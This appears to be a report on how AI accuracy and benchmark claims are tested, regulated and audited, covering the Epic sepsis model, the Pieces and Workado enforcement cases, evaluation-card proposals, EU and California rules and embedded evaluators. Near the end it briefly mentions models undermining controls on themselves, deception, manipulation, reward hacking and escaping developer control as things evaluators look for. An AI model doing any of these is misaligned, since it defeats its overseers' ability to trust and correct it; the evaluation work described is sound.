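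Most of the new version's alerts were still false. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of its alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. A hospital therefore can't tell from an AUC, even a correct one, how many false alarms its staff will face.

A hospital also can't copy another hospital's settings. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. On Epic's advice, the study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and a hospital could not rely on the model for them.

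Results also depend on what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 validation of the new version, found an AUC of 0.86 when it gave each hospital stay one result. When it judged every prediction separately, the AUC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The second result is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score triggered a new alert. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, but that doesn't make the first alert more likely to be right.

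In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version. The published evidence gives them good reason to switch, but it does not show that switching would save lives, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the effect on deaths. A hospital could first run the new version silently on its own patients, as Penda Health did with its AI adviser in Kenya.

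### Pieces and the "severe hallucination rate"

Hospitals could check Epic's alert against their own records of who developed sepsis, but an AI-written summary is harder to check because somebody has to compare it with the patient's file. Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000 (the same limit). At least four major Texas hospitals used the product.

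Pieces used "hallucination" for incorrect or misleading output, whereas Artificial Analysis uses it for guesses on questions that a model can't answer. A hospital would also need to know what makes an error severe, and whether the rate is per summary or per statement. If reviewers found 2,000 errors in 100,000 summaries but classified none as severe, the rate of severe errors would be zero, even though there was one error for every 50 summaries.

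Rates this low are also very hard to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 and find none. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check. Software could have checked them faster, but the company would then have needed to know how many errors the software missed.

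In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. In its press release, his office called the company's advertised figures "likely inaccurate" but gave no other error rate, so the case is weak evidence about how often the software made mistakes.

The agreement lasts five years and carries no fine. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* lists its main requirements:

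- If Pieces advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must clearly state what the measure means and how it calculated the result.
- It must not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products, including how it tests and trains them.
- It must tell customers what data and models it used in training, what the products are for, and what their known limits and risks are.

Pieces may use an independent auditor instead of disclosing its definitions and methods, according to Goodwin's *Texas AG Enters Into Settlement With Provider of Gen AI Tools* (2024). An audit could be more useful to a hospital than a definition, since few hospitals could repeat the measurement.

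Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and says it reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), it said the press release misrepresented the agreement, which does not mention the products' safety. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. That is a fair point, but it makes the company's own definition even more important to a buyer.

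### Workado's 98% detector

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. From September 2023 to August 2024, unlimited use cost $49 a month. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and told customers that it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, however, two Norwegian students, not Workado, built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic text, and Workado did not test the model on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted.

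The students had been careful to say what their accuracy figures covered. A model card from the same project, Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, lists 98.2% accuracy for this kind of detector under the heading "in-domain", meaning on text like its training data. The project also included detectors trained on Wikipedia introductions and on a mixture of Wikipedia and academic text. Workado used the one trained only on academic text and advertised it as if its training had been much broader.

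The students' tests on non-academic text gave much lower results. The FTC publicised the case in April 2025, citing "just 53 percent" from independent testing. The tests were independent of Workado, but the model's own developers ran them. The exact figure, 53.2%, is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it detected. Its best overall accuracy on a mixture of human and AI texts was 74.5%.

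The complaint's comparison of the detector to a coin toss is too harsh. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, compared with half for a coin toss. The detector was still a poor basis for accusing anyone of using AI. If a magazine received 1,000 articles, 100 of them written by AI, the detector would flag 53 of the AI articles and 38 of the human ones at these rates, so about four in ten flagged articles would be human-written. Even if the detector classified about 98.3% of both kinds correctly, more than one in eight flagged articles would be human-written.

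### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) sets out two ways an accuracy claim can violate the US ban on deceptive business practices. The claim can be false or misleading, or the company can lack evidence for it when it makes the claim. A company that advertises 98% accuracy without testing has therefore violated the ban even if a later test finds 98%.

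Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars it from making any claim about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts. Workado needs the evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it, and must weigh it against everything else known on the subject. It must also keep records of:

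- the test protocol, the reasons for the chosen measures, and the test data
- the steps it took to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected use
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices

The second item guards against contamination, and the third addresses the main fault in Workado's claim. A confusion matrix would have shown the poor detection rate that a single accuracy figure hides.

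Workado doesn't have to give these records to customers, however. In its earlier analysis, the FTC described a requirement to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order doesn't include it. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked for mandatory independent testing. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement, but anyone who wants an independent test will have to arrange it.

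The order lasts 20 years, and breaking it can bring civil penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025). The FTC can also set aside an order, as it did in December 2025 with its 2024 order against another AI company, Rytr, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026).

### How far the rule reaches model cards

The students' model card and Workado's advertisements gave almost the same accuracy figure, but the students claimed it for research abstracts, while Workado applied it to many kinds of text from several AI systems. A benchmark score in a model card is fairly safe legally as long as it describes the result of a particular test, because the developer has the logs to prove it. The legal risk grows when a company uses the score to suggest how well the product will do a customer's work. Meta's announcement for Llama 4 would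 be harder to defend than most model cards, because Meta promoted a downloadable model with the score of a version that nobody could download.

A score can also become misleading after new evidence appears. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro without mentioning OpenAI's July audit of the test. The Workado order does not bind Anthropic, but under similar terms the company would have had to consider the audit before using the score to promote the model's coding ability.

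Selling to businesses does not exempt a company from such laws, since Texas used its consumer protection law against Pieces, which sold to hospitals. It is less clear how much evidence a developer would need. Crowell & Moring expects regulators to want information about both testing and training, but notes that the standards are still developing.

The FTC's recent AI cases have mostly concerned cruder claims than benchmark scores, and none of the cases described here depended on a score in a model card. DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases on deceptive AI marketing since April 2025, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave. Simpson Thacher's June update described an action over marketing services that were sold as AI-powered, which the FTC alleged was false.

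A draft FTC policy statement from July 2026 could widen the rule. The FTC argues that AI companies have marketed their products as giving the most reliable answer possible, so secretly steering a model away from correct answers can deceive users (summarised in Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026)). The draft is not about benchmarks, but if general marketing about accuracy amounts to a promise, a launch post full of high scores might too. Szóka, Jung and Boulton oppose the draft for the think tank TechFreedom in *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). They argue that AI services' express claims about accuracy and fairness cannot be grounds for a deception case.

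The 2026 cases that came closest to involving a published AI score were from the National Advertising Division, an advertising industry self-regulation body whose decisions are not court rulings. *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) reports that in June the Division opened its fourth AI inquiry in 12 months, into Kami Vision's fall detection system. According to Mondaq, the Division explained in a decision on a bassinet advertised as interpreting babies' cries that judging an AI claim requires examining the training data and the model's performance on new data. That test would have exposed the problem with Workado's figure.

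The division also reviewed SafelyYou, which sells fall detection to care homes and advertised "over 99% accuracy". It closed that case on 3 August, according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*. Falls are even rarer than sepsis when a camera watches all day. If a resident falls once in a 30-day month and the system makes a decision every minute, a detector that never reports a fall is right in 43,199 of 43,200 minutes, or 99.998% of the time. SafelyYou may have calculated its figure differently. A care home would learn more from knowing how many falls the system missed and how many false alarms it raised per resident each week.

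## Evaluation Cards and disclosure rules: tying a claim to its evidence

Workado's customers could have judged its 98.3% figure if the company had stated in the advertisement that the figure came from tests on research abstracts. Several research groups have designed standard forms that would attach this kind of information to every published score. The law already requires some of this information, but mainly for severe risks, and often only regulators see the details.

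### Four questions about a published score

In June 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, an alliance of evaluation researchers, released *Evaluation Cards*, a paper describing software that collects published scores from leaderboards, testing tools and contributors, matches up different names for the same model or benchmark, and shows what is missing from each report. Developers don't have to fill in a form. At the time of the paper, the software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

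Each result comes with four signals. The project sets no pass marks, so the last column gives the closest equivalent to a pass rate for each signal.

| Signal | Question | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the report give the settings needed to re-run the test? | 3.5% of results had the minimum settings |
| Reporting completeness | How many of 28 items about the benchmark and its results are filled in? | The median benchmark had 10.7%, or about three items |
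| Provenance | Who reported the score, and did anyone else? | 1.8% of pairings of a model with a benchmark had more than one source |
| Comparability | Do different sources agree? | 48.1% of 181 comparable cases agreed to within 5% |

For an ordinary test, the minimum settings to report are the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. For agents, they also include the harness, the plan for the test and its limits. None of the agent benchmark results included the plan and the limits.

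Developers did worse than outsiders on this signal. Where both had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none. Developers may still have published some settings elsewhere, because the software reads structured records and can miss a setting that appears only in the text of a long system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, lists the harness and the number of trials for Terminal-Bench 4.0. But a buyer comparing ten models is unlikely to search ten such documents, so scattered information is also a problem.

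The comparability figure is the least certain. A gap above 5% appeared in only 7.2% of all pairings with more than one source, but in 51.9% of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure. The 5% threshold is the same for every test, although a gap of that size could easily arise by chance on a test with 50 questions but hardly on one with 5,000.

A simpler feature of the cards, the address given to each score, may help buyers more. The address has up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any larger index it belongs to, the benchmark itself, the part of it used, and the scoring rule. An address that included the scoring rule would probably have prevented the confusion over Claude Opus 5's two very different AutomationBench scores.

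### A one-page summary and a pass mark

*EvalCards*, a 2025 proposal led by researchers at the University of Copenhagen, is a short form that the developer completes. It lists the languages and types of input tested, gives the measure and prompting method beside every score, and has space for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The team filled in sample cards from published reports. Its card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, leaves the measure blank for six of the 11 capability tests and has no safety results.

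The Copenhagen team also wants a public procedure for disputing a score, with a named team responsible for replies, published deadlines, and a correction or a new test if the complaint is right. Neither the 2019 model card nor the automated Evaluation Cards give buyers such a procedure.

Even a complete and accurate card does not establish whether the score is good enough. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) requires the organisation deploying the system to write down a pass mark for the average and another for each criterion before any scores arrive, so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit the result. The system must reach all of them, because an average alone could hide a failure on one criterion.

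Komarla and Szymanski's first published card, from October 2026, shows how easy it is to skip setting pass marks in advance. It covers a tool from the nonprofit Redo.io that turns sentencing statistics into draft reports for lawyers bringing racial-bias claims in California. An AI judge gave the drafts an average of 0.92 out of 1 across nine criteria. Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge that they had not set any pass marks beforehand. After seeing the scores, they chose 0.80 for each criterion as an illustration. The tool would have failed two criteria at that mark, with 0.74 for comparing statistical methods and 0.75 for stating the limits of the data. They decided to revise the tool before releasing it.

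Human scores would not have settled the matter. Three experts gave the drafts 0.96 for stating the limits of the data, well above the AI judge's 0.75, but their agreement across all the criteria was barely better than chance. The scoring guide needed work before a pass mark based on it could be relied on.

### When the buyer's work differs from the test

Even a well-documented average score can mislead a particular buyer. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains that AI systems are often good at one task and poor at another that looks similar. A benchmark contains one mixture of tasks and each organisation has its own, so a system with a high average can fail at the work a particular firm does most. Gans therefore wants developers to report scores by type of task, so that buyers can calculate an average for their own mixture.

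*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a related paper by Gans, gives the formula. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the model's scores on each type of task, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of those types in the buyer's work:

Buyer's expected score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 60% of unusual ones. Routine tasks make up 80% of the benchmark but only 40% of the buyer's work.

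Benchmark: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

Buyer: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%

The buyer should expect 26 failures in every 100 tasks, more than twice the 12 that the published average suggests. The 14-point difference is the change in the mixture (40 points) multiplied by the gap between the two scores (35 points). If the model were equally good at both types of task, changing the mixture would not affect the failure rate.

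The choice of model can change too. A rival that succeeds on 85% of routine tasks and 80% of unusual ones would score 84% on the benchmark and lose by four points, but on the buyer's work it would score 82% and win by eight.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, only 20 of them are unusual, and the 60% score on them has a standard error of about 11 points. The published average has a standard error of only about 3 points because unusual tasks count for a fifth of it, but they count for three fifths of the buyer's average, which raises the standard error to nearly 7 points. Developers should therefore publish the number of tasks of each type along with the scores.

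The correction can favour the buyer. Terminal-Bench dropped easier tasks, so a firm whose command-line work is mostly simple may get better results than the benchmark suggests. But Gans's theoretical model predicts that users will usually do worse than the average. He compares AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across is on the long spans, which are weaker. The comparison holds if a model's weak areas make up a large part of real work, which a buyer has to check. The other paper's abstract makes a more cautious claim, that buyers lose out when the system is worst at the tasks they use it for most.

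A buyer who can recognise unusual tasks in advance can improve on the 74% average success rate by giving the model only the routine tasks. These make up 40% of the work, and the buyer can expect 95% of them to succeed. Reporting only the average therefore obscures part of the model's value as well as part of its risk.

Tasks may need different weights because they differ in value as well as frequency. Kochenderfer, Reuel and Koyejo (2026) point out that a plain average treats every question as equally valuable. If one invoice in a hundred accounts for half of a company's spending, the company should weight it accordingly. Such weights are partly a matter of opinion, so whoever chooses them should state them and try others. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives school mathematics a weight of 40%, easier competition mathematics 30%, science questions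 20% and truthfulness 10%. It then recalculates the results with other weights and warns against relying on small differences in the weighted score.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act covers ordinary performance tests, but it mostly requires developers to disclose the results to regulators only. Under Article 53, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation that includes its testing process and evaluation results, and must give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities if they ask. Open models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. Businesses that build products on a model are entitled to enough information to understand its abilities and limits, but the Act's list of what they must receive does not include benchmark scores.

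The duties are stricter for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. *EvalCards* would add evidence from these evaluations to its form.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets more detailed requirements. Before releasing such a model, signatories send the AI Office a report on its systemic risks. In it, they explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they tried to bring out the model's full ability. They also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can judge the test. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar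 to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes more information public but covers fewer subjects. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, who must publish a report when they release a new one, including its intended uses and any general restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's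 control. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Neither law requires a developer to tell the public which harness or effort level produced a coding score. Anthropic could leave OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro out of its system card because California's rules on risk reports do not cover claims about coding ability. Those rules could apply if a developer used such a score in a risk assessment, as OpenAI once did with SWE-bench Verified. Otherwise, performance claims fall under the consumer protection laws that the FTC and Texas used against Workado and Pieces, which are usually enforced only after an investigation.

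A separate EU rule, Article 15 of the AI Act, requires sellers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. This is much closer to what a buyer needs, but it covers finished products in certain fields, not the general-purpose models in launch tables. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

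The United States has no equivalent federal law. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent outside auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard to check against.

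### Who can check the evidence

Outsiders cannot verify much of a system card without seeing the logs and training data behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting some evaluators see this material on their premises, though the two companies set different terms.

Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools at Anthropic, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and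 more limited rights to publish.

The right to comment on removals matters because readers who see only the public report cannot tell whether the removed passages fill a gap in its argument. METR had already worked this way on a smaller scale. In May 2026, it published two versions of its review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk by automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that the report's section on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

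OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which gives readers some protection if its access proves too restricted. Transluce's project is more relevant to benchmark scores because it checks OpenAI's tests as well as its models. The nonprofit's *Announcing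 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of how well the company's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company's pilot program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot may satisfy the White House Accord.

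A reliable evaluation requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Solaiman has a stake in the matter because she co-wrote *Evaluation Cards* and Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluating its models.

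All these evaluators mainly look for dangers, so a firm that wants to know whether a coding score is sound cannot assume that METR or Apollo has checked it.

### One score written out in full

"Claude Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0" leaves out information a buyer would need to use the score. The entry below adds these details, mostly from Anthropic's system card, which is unusually detailed for this test. The limits on use follow from that information.

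| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fable 5.1 passed 55.8% of attempts at the 66 command-line tasks in this benchmark |
| Version tested | Claude Fable 5.1 at its release in September 2026, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Version 4.1 has the same tasks with updated graders |
| Harness | Claude Code, at the effort level given in the system card |
| Trials | 15 per task, 990 in total |
| Error | Standard error of about 1.6 points for a repeat of the same tasks, and between 1.6 and 6.1 points for new tasks of the same kind |
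| Contamination check | *For Anthropic to complete:* results of a search for the tasks in the training data, and of a check of the logs for copied solutions |
| Who ran it | Anthropic. Its scores for two other Claude models were within 2.5 points of the public leaderboard's |
| Uses supported | Putting the model on a shortlist for command-line work, or deciding whether an upgrade from Fable 5 (42.0%) is worth testing |
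| Uses not supported | Letting the model manage servers unattended, predicting its success rate on a firm's own jobs, or paying much more for it than for Opus 5 (52.3%) |

The last two rows take the most judgment. Anthropic can't foresee every use, but it knows that the grading doesn't account for how much damage a failed attempt does. That is reason enough to warn against unattended use. An even better entry would add the score for each type of task, as Gans recommends, and the share of attempts in which safeguards passed the work to another model.

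### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Software could fill in most of each entry by copying the version, harness, settings and number of trials from the test logs, so developers that publish hundreds of scores would not have to write a page about each. *EvalCards* also rules out requiring extra tests that would need an unreasonable amount of computing power. The contamination check takes the most work, but Anthropic has searched its training data for some benchmarks before, and a developer could begin with the few scores in its launch post.

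Secrecy is a better reason for withholding a detail than for hiding that it was withheld. A company can keep its internal test harness private and still state that it used one and that outsiders cannot repeat the test. Benchmark makers can publish the number of questions and the score for each type without releasing the questions. California's law is a useful model. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their published reports, but they must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

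The objection about box-ticking is the hardest to answer. *Evaluation Cards* measures whether information is present, not whether the test is good. Even with a full set of entries, many of SWE-bench Pro's tasks would still have been broken in 2025. A developer could also write the same cautious sentence under "uses not supported" for every model, as companies do with legal disclaimers.

Two of the proposals make empty answers harder to give. Under the Copenhagen team's complaints procedure, someone could have asked Anthropic to explain its SWE-bench Pro score in light of OpenAI's audit, and Anthropic would have had to reply by a published deadline. Komarla and Szymanski propose setting a pass mark in advance, which commits the buyer in a similar way. The firm with the web servers could write into its contract that it will pay for a full year only if the agent completes at least 45 of 50 unpublished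 repair jobs and damages nothing. Neither the vendor nor the firm's own managers could lower the standard after seeing the result.
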